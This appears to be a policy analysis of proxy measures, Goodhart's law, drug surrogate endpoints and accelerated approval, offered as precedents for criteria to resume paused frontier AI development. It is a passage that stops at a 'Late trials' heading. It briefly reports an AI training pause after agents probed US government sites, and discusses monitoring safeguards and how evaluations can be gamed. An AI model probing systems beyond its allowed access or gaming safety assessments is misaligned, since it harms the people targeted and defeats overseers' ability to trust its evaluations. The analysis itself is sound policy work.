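# Proxy measures in drug, bank and nuclear regulation as precedents for criteria to resume paused AI development

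## How can a measure replace the outcome it stands for?

A proxy is something measurable that a decision-maker relies on in place of the outcome that matters. Regulators use proxies because outcomes tend to arrive too late to inform the decision. Waiting to learn how long patients live could keep a useful medicine from them for years, so a drug reviewer may accept a laboratory value or a scan instead. A bank supervisor who wants to know whether a bank will survive the next crisis looks at the ratio of its capital to its assets. A reactor inspector cannot wait for an accident to find out whether a plant was safe. Anyone deciding whether a company may resume paused work on an advanced AI system must also rely on evidence available now, because any harm would come later.

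A proxy works as long as it moves with the outcome it stands for. In metric displacement, effort and attention shift from the outcome to the proxy. Cheating can cause this, but it also happens among honest people who follow the rules carefully. Economists, sociologists and AI researchers have each described part of it.

### Pauses and resumption criteria

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it trails the best existing systems by a year or less. A pause is a halt to the training, testing or deployment of such a system. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported a pause at OpenAI in September 2026. Two months later, Anthropic put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until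 at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

A resumption criterion is a condition that must hold before paused work continues. OpenAI said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. This is a safeguard criterion, because it concerns protections around the model, such as security against theft, monitoring of the model's actions and limits on access. An alignment criterion concerns whether the model itself reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. The two need different evidence, because an inspector can test monitoring by staging a fake attack, but nobody has a comparable test of how a model will behave in untried situations. They overlap somewhat, since monitoring also limits the damage a misaligned model can do, but Brundage and colleagues make a similar separation when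 they list misuse and information security apart from unintended model behaviour among the risks that auditors should cover.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Merton

The best-known account of how proxies fail comes from British monetary policy. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, when economists disagreed about whether the demand for money was predictable. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalled that the Bank asked him to test this on British data. The results, published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. If so, the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone, without the direct limits on lending that had applied to the main banks more or less continuously since 1939. The authorities removed those limits in 1971.

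The relationship broke down within a couple of years. Banks now competed for deposits by offering much higher interest rates, and broad money (which includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain. Some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a bank loan and depositing the money straight back, which increased the measured money stock without financing anything. Narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, continued to behave as the equations predicted. Goodhart saw that estimated relationships also failed in most other developed countries, and that the failure was almost always worst for the definition of money that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator.

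Goodhart turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" in a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, later reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). As worded in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), Goodhart's law is that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later and much broader paraphrase.

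The cause of the surge in broad money behind Goodhart's law is disputed. Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart's view that the change of regime explains a large part of the surge is an informed judgement by someone who was there. Broad money also kept some of its value as an indicator. Its surge and later slowdown came before those of inflation, which persuaded British monetarists that they had been watching the right measure. Comparing definitions of money gives stronger evidence, because it sets the chosen indicator against the others in the same years.

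Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, reached a similar conclusion in the same decade and added a second harm. He argued that the more a quantitative indicator counts in social decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that a police force solves. Where police were under pressure to raise it, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglar had probably not committed. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, but the example illustrates how a corrupted measure can do harm beyond leaving a regulator uninformed, in this case by changing who went to prison and for how long.

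The sociologist Robert Merton described how following rules can replace the purpose they serve, even when nobody is gaming them. In a 1940 essay reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), Merton argues that a large organisation needs reliable behaviour and therefore trains its officials to be strict about rules. The officials come to value strictness in itself and stop thinking of the rules as means to a purpose. They then cannot adapt to an unforeseen case, so the habits that make the organisation efficient in general make it fail in that instance. Promotion and pensions strengthen the effect by rewarding conformity.

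Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot of Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau ruled that the Antarctic voyage had interrupted his residence, although he had sailed on a ship under the American flag as a member of an American expedition. Presumably the rule existed to establish a real attachment to the country, and Balchen had shown that about as well as anyone could. This is only one case, and Merton argues from how offices work without measuring how often this happens. But it widens the problem, because an inspectorate can put a measure ahead of the goal it serves even when the firms it inspects do nothing to cause this.

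### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of failure under Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A remedy for one may do nothing for another. *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work, illustrates all four with height as a proxy for basketball skill.

Regressional failure comes from noise, so it affects every imperfect measure. The proxy can be written as M = G + e, where G is the goal and e is random error. Selecting the cases with the highest M selects for high e as well as high G, so G tends to be lower than M suggests. If G and e are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate who scores 20 points above the mean on M will, on average, be only 10 points above the mean on G. For example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person in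 their twenties would probably play worse than the best player, who was six foot three.

Extremal failure happens when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its usual relationship to the outcome no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at eight foot eleven, grew to that height because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. The correlation between height and skill came from people of ordinary heights, so it could not be used to predict Wadlow's skill.

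In the causal case, someone intervenes on the proxy, or on something connected with it, through a causal path that does not include the goal. A person who notices that basketball players are tall might take up basketball in order to grow. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a planner who uses accurate measurements of wind speed to site windmills, then builds so many in one place that they slow the wind.

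Adversarial failure requires other people to exploit the measure. Aspiring professional players who know that teams select for height may lie about theirs. Manheim and Garrabrant also put the cobra effect in this category. It is named after a story, which they say may be legend, that the authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people began to breed them.

The harm from over-selection depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same equation, M = G + e. With normally distributed errors, the law holds only in a very weak form. G falls short of what a high M suggests, but a higher M still goes with a higher G on average. If very large errors are common enough, more common than very large values of G, the law becomes strong, and among the top scores a higher M goes with a lower G. A regulator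 who sees only the scores cannot easily tell which case applies.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's original version of the classification, disputes that the regressional type is Goodhart's law at all. The objection has some merit, because the correlation in the regressional case doesn't collapse under pressure. It was imperfect from the start, and selection only exposes this. The reply also points to further types that the four categories give little prominence. Many of these are easier to describe as a relationship between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and has other interests too. Regulators and firms usually have this relationship, and economists have a well-developed theory of it.

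### Rewarding one task among several

In most early principal-agent models, the agent had a single task. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave the agent several, and introduced the problem through a dispute about paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

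In the model, the agent's cost depends only on total effort, so more effort on one task makes effort on the others dearer. The agent will work up to some level without any reward, on the assumption that people take some pleasure in their jobs, and needs an incentive to go beyond it. Take a builder who is renovating a house. Effort t₁ goes into things that the owner cannot measure, such as attention to detail. Effort t₂ goes into finishing on time, which the owner can measure, if imperfectly. The owner pays

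pay = αx + β,

where x is measured punctuality, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed sum. The value of the job to the owner rises with both kinds of effort but is zero if t₁ is zero, however promptly the builder finishes.

If the owner sets α above zero, an hour on speed earns the builder a bonus and an hour on detail does not, so the builder puts all effort into speed, t₁ falls to zero and the job is worthless. With α at zero, the builder has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the unrewarded hours as the owner asks. A negative α makes the builder neglect punctuality and reduces total effort. The best contract of this form therefore pays a fixed sum with no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable, and even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

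This stark result depends on the strong assumptions that the unmeasured task is indispensable and that the two tasks compete for the same effort. If work on one makes the other easier, then in Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework the measured task should earn a larger reward. More generally, they find that the case for rewarding any activity weakens as performance in competing activities becomes harder to measure. They cite some supporting evidence from the electronic components industry, where the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives. The model predicts that employed sales staff's pay will depend less on commission than independent representatives' pay.

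A regulator can borrow only part of the remedy. An employer can pay a flat wage and ask for balanced effort, but a body that licenses drugs or lets reactors restart gives a large reward whenever it approves an application, and it cannot remove that reward entirely and still have a decision to make. Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe other methods, such as giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, or restricting the activities that compete for the agent's time.

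### A firm with 100 hours

Some invented numbers make the mechanism concrete. A firm has 100 hours before an assessment. An hour of safety work adds 1 to safety and 1 to the score. An hour of test preparation adds 3 to the score and nothing to safety. The pass mark is 90. With s hours of safety work and p hours of preparation, safety equals s and the score equals s + 3p. The firm can reach exactly 90 in many ways, among them these:

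| Safety work (hours) | Test preparation (hours) | Hours left over | Score | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 60 | 10 | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| 30 | 20 | 50 | 90 | 30 |
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 90 | 0 |

The regulator sees only the score column. Before there was a pass mark, firms had no reason to prepare for the test, so the score equalled safety exactly. Anyone who studied those firms carefully would have found a perfect correlation and recommended the score as a proxy. Once permission depends on the score, a firm that prepares for the test saves 60 hours compared with one that does the safety work, and can spend that time on its products.

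Raising the pass mark to 120 makes things worse, because 100 hours of safety work yield only 100 points. Even a firm that cares only about safety must then spend at least 10 hours on preparation, which leaves at most 90 for safety work. If firms compete for the highest score and use all their hours, the score equals 300 − 2s, where s is the hours of safety work, so a firm that does none ranks highest.

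This all depends on the rate of 3 points per hour. If an hour of preparation added only half a point, a firm would need at least 80 hours of safety work to reach 90, and the original pass mark would work reasonably well. So the score's past correlation with safety is weaker evidence for the pass mark than it seems. The regulator also needs to know the easiest way to raise the score without raising safety, and the firm is usually better placed to find that out.

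The economist John Kay describes a British target for ambulances to reach emergency calls within eight minutes. The services largely met it, but analysis then found a strikingly large number of responses recorded at between seven and a half and eight minutes. Staff may have adjusted the recorded times, or dispatchers may have favoured calls they could just reach in time over both shorter and longer trips. Kay argues that the figures cannot show which happened, or whether patients got a better or worse service.

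### Why regulators keep choosing measures they can audit

Regulators have good reasons to be wary of relying on expert judgement instead of a measure. A firm that knows the threshold in advance can prepare for it, and an inspector has grounds to refuse a firm that falls below it. The regulator can also use the threshold to compare applicants. If a refused applicant goes to court, a decision based on a rule and a measurement is easier to defend than one based on an official's unease.

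Fixed criteria also limit favouritism, because an inspector with discretion to waive a requirement for a good reason could also use it to help a friend. Merton's essay is mostly about the damage that rules do, but he grants that they protect subordinates from arbitrary action by their superiors. He also observes that people respond to personal treatment in a public office with words like "graft" and "nepotism".

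The historian Theodore Porter gave a political explanation for this in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He started from the observation that numbers commonly mark the boundary between what people accept as safe and what they think dangerous, according to *In Numbers We Trust* in Issues in Science and Technology. He argued that quantification spreads where outsiders distrust private judgement and experts are too weak to resist. In medicine, doctors kept their personal judgement in diagnosis, while drug regulators had enough power to impose objective measures on the evaluation of drugs, according to Surfing Complexity's *book review trust in numbers* (2024). On this view, an auditable measure is partly a substitute for trust, and a regulator who gave it up would need another source of trust.

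AI companies have little of that trust. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", and want independent auditors who have access to non-public information and follow a standardised process. They also warn that such audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and want the criteria protected against gaming. OpenAI's stated condition for resuming training depends on the company's own confidence, which avoids the checkbox problem but gives outsiders nothing to check.

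Requiring criteria to be auditable leads to measurability bias, the tendency to choose criteria that can be measured over those that matter more. The legal scholar Galit Sarfaty, whose paper The Regulatory Review summarised, warns that reliance on indicators can hide an institution's unquantifiable policies. Safeguards are easier to inspect than alignment, so criteria for resuming a paused AI system that were chosen for ease of audit would mostly concern safeguards, even if weak safeguards were not the reason for the pause.

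## Why can a drug improve a surrogate endpoint and still harm patients?

A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory value, image or other marker used in a drug trial as a substitute for measuring how patients feel, function or survive. The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint came to light in 1989 and did not require anyone to game the measure. Doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that improved the marker as hoped, but more of the patients died.

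### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Doctors had sensible reasons to give heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Of the patients who recovered from a heart attack, 8 to 15 per cent died within the following year, according to the registry record for the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. About half of these deaths were sudden, presumably because the heart's rhythm failed. Survivors with frequent premature beats from the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, were at higher risk, and several drugs could suppress those beats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one of them, flecainide, in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. More than a quarter of a million Americans a year took flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, after a heart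 attack, according to Fleming and Powers (2012) in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*.

The evidence that this saved lives was weak. Beta-blockers did reduce deaths after heart attacks, but they have many effects besides steadying the heart's rhythm. No other rhythm drug had shown a significant benefit, and some had not even shown a favourable trend. But most of the trials were small, and the researchers had not selected patients with frequent extra beats and may have used the wrong drugs or doses. In 1982 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study of 500 patients, which showed that a proper trial was feasible but was too small to show any effect on mortality.

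The full trial began enrolling in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a target of 4,400 patients. Patients were eligible if they had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six premature beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried the study drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) openly to find one that suppressed the beats. Only patients who responded went on to the double-blind stage, where they were randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the trial and 1,727 had reached the double-blind stage. This design favoured the surrogate, because a drug had already suppressed the premature beats of every patient in both arms before the comparison began.

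In April 1989 the organisers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial. *Preliminary report* (1989) gave 56 deaths among 730 patients on the two drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo, after ten months on average. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The final analysis, which appeared as *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991), covered slightly more patients:

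| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate an effect, but even the lower end of the confidence interval is a 60 per cent increase in deaths. The same excess among a quarter of a million patients would be about 12,000 deaths, although patients in everyday practice may have differed from those in the trial. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths. There was also no warning from milder events, since fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and angina were no more common on the drugs than on placebo.

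Moricizine also suppressed the beats and had not yet shown the same harm, so the investigators kept testing it in patients at higher risk. They stopped that part of the trial too, in August 1991. Patients had an excess of cardiac deaths in their first two weeks on the drug, and *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

The investigators wrote in 1989 that they did not know whether the result applied to other kinds of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that cardiologists have since extended it to heart conditions that the trial never covered.

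### Why a correlate is not a surrogate

Premature heartbeats were correlated with a higher risk of sudden death, but it was a mistake to treat them as a surrogate for it. As the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets wrote in 1996, "a correlate does not a surrogate make". For example, cancer patients whose tumours shrink during treatment live longer than those whose tumours do not. This correlation would appear whether the drug extended their lives or the shrinkage only identified stronger patients who would have lived longer anyway.

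Fleming and DeMets diagrammed the causal pathways by which a marker can mislead, and Fleming and Powers later revised the diagrams with newer cases. A marker may not be on the causal pathway to the outcome. For example, pregnant women with HIV are more likely to infect their babies if they have few CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus attacks. But the amount of virus in the mother's body drives both the cell count and the infection risk, so a drug that raised her CD4 count late in pregnancy without reducing the virus would not protect the child.

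Many diseases cause harm through several pathways, and a marker may reflect only one of them. In a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines, the one with better results on two leading antibody measures reduced cases by 58 per cent, while the other reduced them by 85 per cent, probably because it also provoked immunity to other parts of the bacterium. A marker can also miss a real benefit. In chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder, interferon gamma cut serious infections by 70 per cent without any detectable effect on the killing of bacteria in laboratory tests. The researchers had seriously considered using those tests as their main measure, and would probably have rejected an effective drug if they had.

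Even when the marker is on the main pathway, researchers may not know how much it has to change, or for how long, to help patients. The clot-dissolving drug reteplase restored full blood flow within 90 minutes in 60 per cent of heart attack patients, against 45 per cent for the older alteplase. But in a trial of 15,000 patients, 30-day mortality was 7.43 per cent on reteplase and 7.22 per cent on alteplase. The difference could be due to chance, but reteplase did not show the expected advantage. When researchers went back to the earlier data, they found that reteplase had been behind alteplase in restoring blood flow at 30 minutes.

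Fleming and Powers think the heart drugs probably killed patients through off-target effects, which act outside the pathway on which the marker lies. A kidney trial shows how easy such effects are to miss. It compared standard and high doses of epoetin, which raises the haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells), in 1,233 patients with end-stage disease. In both groups, patients with a higher haematocrit did better, so a researcher who looked only at that correlation would have recommended the high dose. The high dose did raise the haematocrit, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30 per cent, partly by causing blood clots.

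### An invented drug

Suppose that 3 per cent of untreated patients die within a year. A new drug lowers a marker, and from everything known about the marker, a fall of that size should reduce mortality to 2 per cent. The drug also has a second effect, perhaps on clotting, which the marker does not register and which adds 3 percentage points. Mortality on the drug is then

3 − 1 + 3 = 5 per cent.

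The regulator expects the drug to reduce deaths among 1,000 patients from 30 to 20. Instead, 50 die. Lowering the marker prevented 10 deaths, as predicted, but the drug's second effect caused 30.

A trial large enough to detect the change in the marker could easily miss an increase in deaths. With 50 patients in each arm, the expected number of deaths is 1.5 without the drug and 2.5 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Surrogates are attractive because they allow small, short trials, but such trials also collect less evidence about safety.

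The marker would also be the same whatever the size of the second effect. If that effect added half a percentage point to mortality, mortality would be 2.5 per cent and the drug would be worth taking, though its benefit would be half what the marker suggested. If it added one point, the drug would not improve survival.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the year in which the heart trial stopped, the statistician Ross Prentice published the first formal definition of a valid surrogate. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Write T for the outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment. The central criterion is

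P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Prentice's criterion requires the outcome to be independent of the treatment once the surrogate is known, so all of the drug's effect on the outcome has to pass through the surrogate. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome, so the probability of the outcome given the surrogate, P(T | S), cannot equal its overall probability, P(T). *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) gives Prentice's original version, which uses the rate at which patients die or fall ill over time. It also gives a further condition, that any treatment effect on the surrogate must change the average risk of the outcome.

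The invented drug fails the central criterion because knowing whether patients took it still changes the forecast for those with the same marker level. Among patients with a low marker, mortality is 2 per cent without the drug and 5 per cent with it. Prentice's test checks for this by estimating the effect of treatment on the outcome in a regression, then adding the surrogate to see whether the treatment effect disappears. Here the estimated increase in mortality would grow from 2 percentage points to 3, because the drug's effect on the surrogate had masked part of the harm.

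This standard was too strict for practical use. Most drugs act by more than one route, and as the think tank Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) points out, it is rarely realistic to expect a single marker to account for a drug's entire effect. A marker fails the standard even when the effects it misses do no harm. If the invented drug's second effect had prevented deaths, approving the drug on the marker would have been the right decision, but the marker would still have failed as a surrogate.

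A surrogate can also pass the test too easily, because a small trial may not detect the leftover treatment effect and an analyst could mistake that for proof that there is none. Patients with the same marker reading on the drug and on placebo may also differ in other ways, because the drug has already influenced the reading. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, later statisticians objected that the method does not support causal claims. Running the test on a new drug also requires data on the outcome for that drug, and a regulator who has those data hardly needs the surrogate.

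### Comparing effects across trials

Statisticians therefore turned to a more practical question. Over many randomised trials, did the drugs that changed the marker more also change the outcome more? Each trial supplies one point on a graph, and the analyst fits a line:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + error.

The trial-level R squared is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for. It ranges from 0, where a drug's effect on the marker is no help in predicting its effect on the outcome, to 1, where it determines that effect exactly. A drug like flecainide would appear as a point far from the line, and a few such points would lower the R squared. The scatter also yields a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest change in the marker that predicts some benefit with reasonable confidence.

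*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* observes that candidate surrogates usually pass at the level of individual patients, meaning that patients with better markers live longer. They less often pass at the level of trials, where a treatment's effect on the marker must predict its effect on survival.

This method recently led to a regulatory decision on bone density. Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, analysed data on 122,235 people from 22 placebo-controlled trials of osteoporosis drugs. They regressed the reduction in fracture risk on the difference in hip bone density between drug and placebo. With density measured at 24 months, R squared was 0.73 for spinal fractures and 0.71 for all clinical fractures. A drug had to raise density by about 2 percentage points more than placebo for the regression to predict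 fewer clinical fractures. In December 2025 the FDA (2025) accepted the measure as a validated surrogate for trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. The effort took twelve years, although it used existing trials.

Those figures are imprecise despite the large number of patients, because each trial counts as one point and only 14 or 15 trials had the necessary measurements at 24 months. The confidence intervals for R squared run from roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Vilaca and colleagues conclude that the relationship holds whatever the drug's mechanism, but only two of the trials at 24 months tested drugs outside the main type, which slows the breakdown of bone. At 12 months they had five such trials, and R squared for the full set was lower, at 0.59 and 0.46.

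There is no agreed threshold for validating a surrogate endpoint. Germany's health technology institute asks for a correlation whose confidence interval has a lower end of at least 0.85, according to *Raising the bar for using surrogate endpoints in drug regulation*, by Dawoud, Naci and colleagues. Bone density, which the FDA validated, would fall well short of that, since the lower end of its interval corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57.

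### What reviews of existing surrogates found

In cancer, the usual surrogates are tumour shrinkage and progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the disease getting worse. According to *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy*, a drug's effect on either surrogate tends to be weakly or moderately related, across trials, to its effect on overall survival. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* cites a review of 15 validation studies that the FDA conducted on cancer drugs, only one of which found a strong correlation between the surrogate and survival. Occasionally a drug improves the surrogate but shortens survival. Venetoclax, for example, lengthened progression-free survival in patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, but they died sooner than patients on the control treatment.

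A cancer marker may still be useful even if it correlates weakly with survival. When a scan shows a tumour growing, doctors often change the treatment, and the next drug can obscure a real difference in survival between the original trial arms. Results also vary by disease. Dawoud and colleagues list a meta-analysis that supports disease-free survival as a surrogate in early gastric cancer, and others that reject similar measures in breast, rectal and kidney cancer.

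For chronic diseases other than cancer, the larger problem is missing evidence. A team led by the epidemiologist Joshua Wallach took 37 markers from the FDA's table of surrogates and looked for meta-analyses of clinical trials that compared effects on each marker with effects on patients. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024) reports that the team found none for 22 of the markers. For the other 15, it found 54 meta-analyses covering 109 marker-outcome pairs. The meta-analyses gave a correlation or an R squared for 59 of these pairs, and only 10 of the 59 met the team's standard for a high-strength association, an R squared of at least 0.72. The Institute for Progress interprets the results as showing consistently strong associations for three of the 15 markers.

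Some of the 22 markers without a published meta-analysis may still be good surrogates. But drug companies treat the FDA's table as a list of accepted endpoints, and the table does not show how strong the evidence is for any of them. The Institute for Progress complains that the FDA is harder on new markers than on old ones, which it rarely re-examines.

### Markers that earned trust

Blood pressure has about the best record of any surrogate. In June 2005 an FDA advisory committee reviewed randomised trials of blood pressure drugs with a total of 500,000 patients. The size of the fall in systolic pressure reliably predicted the reduction in strokes, heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. The analysts needed so many patients largely because they checked five classes of drug separately, from diuretics to angiotensin receptor blockers, in case one had off-target effects that the others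 lacked. But blood pressure predicted strokes very well, heart attacks and deaths less well, and heart failure poorly.

HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, came to be trusted partly because the virus causes the illness and the drugs act against it. The CD4 count is a step further along in the disease and has proved a weak surrogate for AIDS or death. *Surrogate outcomes* reports that Canada's Common Drug Review, which assessed medicines for public drug plans, accepted viral load in every HIV submission. Fleming and Powers were more cautious in 2012. They ranked large and lasting reductions in viral load as "reasonably likely" to predict benefit in some treatment settings, one level below blood pressure. "Reasonably likely" is the standard for accelerated approval, the US route that lets a drug be sold before later trials confirm its benefit.

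A surrogate that reliably predicts benefit for one class of drug may not do so for a drug that works in a new way. Statins lower LDL cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, and across large trials, larger falls in LDL go with larger reductions in heart attacks. Torcetrapib, a drug from a different class, lowered LDL further when patients took it with a statin, and substantially raised HDL, the so-called good cholesterol. The investigators stopped its main trial early because more patients were dying on the combination than on the statin alone. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which may have contributed to the deaths. Blood pressure, an older and better-tested marker, therefore correctly indicated harm while the cholesterol readings indicated benefit.

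Similarly, the diabetes drug rosiglitazone effectively lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, but later trials gave evidence that it increased heart disease and deaths. Fleming and Powers accept HbA1c as a validated surrogate for damage to small blood vessels in type 2 diabetes, but it had never been validated for heart disease or death. The Canadian reviewers made a similar distinction, never questioning HbA1c for insulin in type 1 diabetes but declining to accept it for two of three oral drugs for type 2.

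Fleming and Powers conclude that evidence supporting a surrogate for one drug applies to another only if the two drugs are similar in the size and duration of their effect on the marker's pathway, in their effects on other pathways of the disease, and in their off-target effects. A regulator can measure a new drug's effect on the marker in a short trial, but has much less evidence about the rest. Even a validated surrogate can become less reliable as treatments change. Progression-free survival predicted overall survival well in trials of traditional chemotherapy for advanced colorectal cancer. The relationship is weaker for newer drugs with different mechanisms, so a regulator who relied on the older trials would now expect too large a gain in overall survival from an improvement in progression-free survival.

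## What happened when drugs were approved first and confirmed later?

Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug in the United States based on its effect on an unvalidated surrogate, as long as the company then runs trials to find out whether patients benefit. If the trials show no benefit, the FDA can take the drug off the market. The trials have often run late, and the FDA has often accepted a second surrogate as confirmation of the first.

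### How the route works

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the AIDS epidemic, when people were dying while companies completed the rigorous trials the law required before they could sell a drug. Its use has since spread from HIV to cancer and rare diseases (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*).

A company must first show that its drug changes a surrogate, or an early clinical result such as the timing of a birth, in people with a serious disease and few other options. The FDA then judges whether the change is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. If it approves the drug, it requires one or more confirmatory trials, which usually run while the drug is on sale. When a trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. When a trial fails, the FDA may withdraw the drug but does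 not have to. The company can demand a hearing before outside advisers before any withdrawal.

The "reasonably likely" standard leaves a lot to judgement. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease in which the body cannot make useful amounts of the protein dystrophin. The surrogate was dystrophin level. People with a milder disease, Becker muscular dystrophy, typically have 10 to 50 per cent of the normal level, and key FDA staff thought a drug would need to raise patients to at least 10 per cent. Patients on eteplirsen reached less than 1 per cent and did no better on a walking test. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, its maker, Sarepta, has missed the deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug.

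### What confirmatory trials of cancer drugs found

The best evidence on accelerated approval comes from cancer drugs, which make up more than 80 per cent of such approvals. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (JAMA, 2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff used public FDA data to find every accelerated approval of a cancer drug from 2013 to 2023. They counted each approved use separately, because one drug can have several, and found 129. They judged benefit only for the 46 uses approved by the end of 2017, so that each had more than five years to produce results. A use passed if a confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

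Twenty of the 46 passed, or 43 per cent. Hayes (2024), in *Study*, a report for the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), gave the detail for the 29 that the FDA had converted to regular approval:

| Status by mid-2023 | Benefit in confirmatory trials | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Converted | Survival and quality of life | 7 |
| Converted | Survival only | 7 |
| Converted | Quality of life only | 6 |
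| Converted | Neither | 9 |
| Withdrawn | Neither | 10 |
| Trials unfinished after a median of 6.3 years | Not yet known | 7 |

Of the 19 uses that had shown neither benefit, the FDA had converted nearly half.

Liu and colleagues also examined the basis for all 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023. The FDA relied on overall survival in 19 and on progression-free survival in 21. In seven it relied on response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrank, sometimes together with how long the shrinkage lasted. It converted the remaining one despite a negative confirmatory trial. All seven conversions on response rate came after 2020, so the evidence the FDA accepts as confirmation seems to have become weaker.

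A second surrogate may still be better evidence than the first, as when a randomised trial measures progression-free survival after a small trial without a control group measured tumour shrinkage. But accelerated approval leaves open whether patients live longer or better, and a trial that measures neither cannot settle this. In *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024), Cliff explains that after conversion to regular approval, the FDA finds it harder to withdraw the drug and to make a company finish further trials. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the regular approval was also for a different use from the original one, often an earlier stage of treatment, so the trial may not have shown whether the first group of patients live longer or better.

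BioCentury, a trade publication, criticized the study in a commentary titled *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice*. The National Pharmaceutical Council, a research body that drug companies fund, published a calmer reply. In *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (2024), Patterson and colleagues point out that a drug can fail to beat the existing treatment and still be useful. Confirmatory trials also tend to enrol patients with less advanced disease, in whom a difference in survival is harder to show. These points could reasonably explain some of the 19 failures. But a company that uses this route accepts a duty to verify the benefit, so a lack of proof after five years should count against the drug.

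### Late trials

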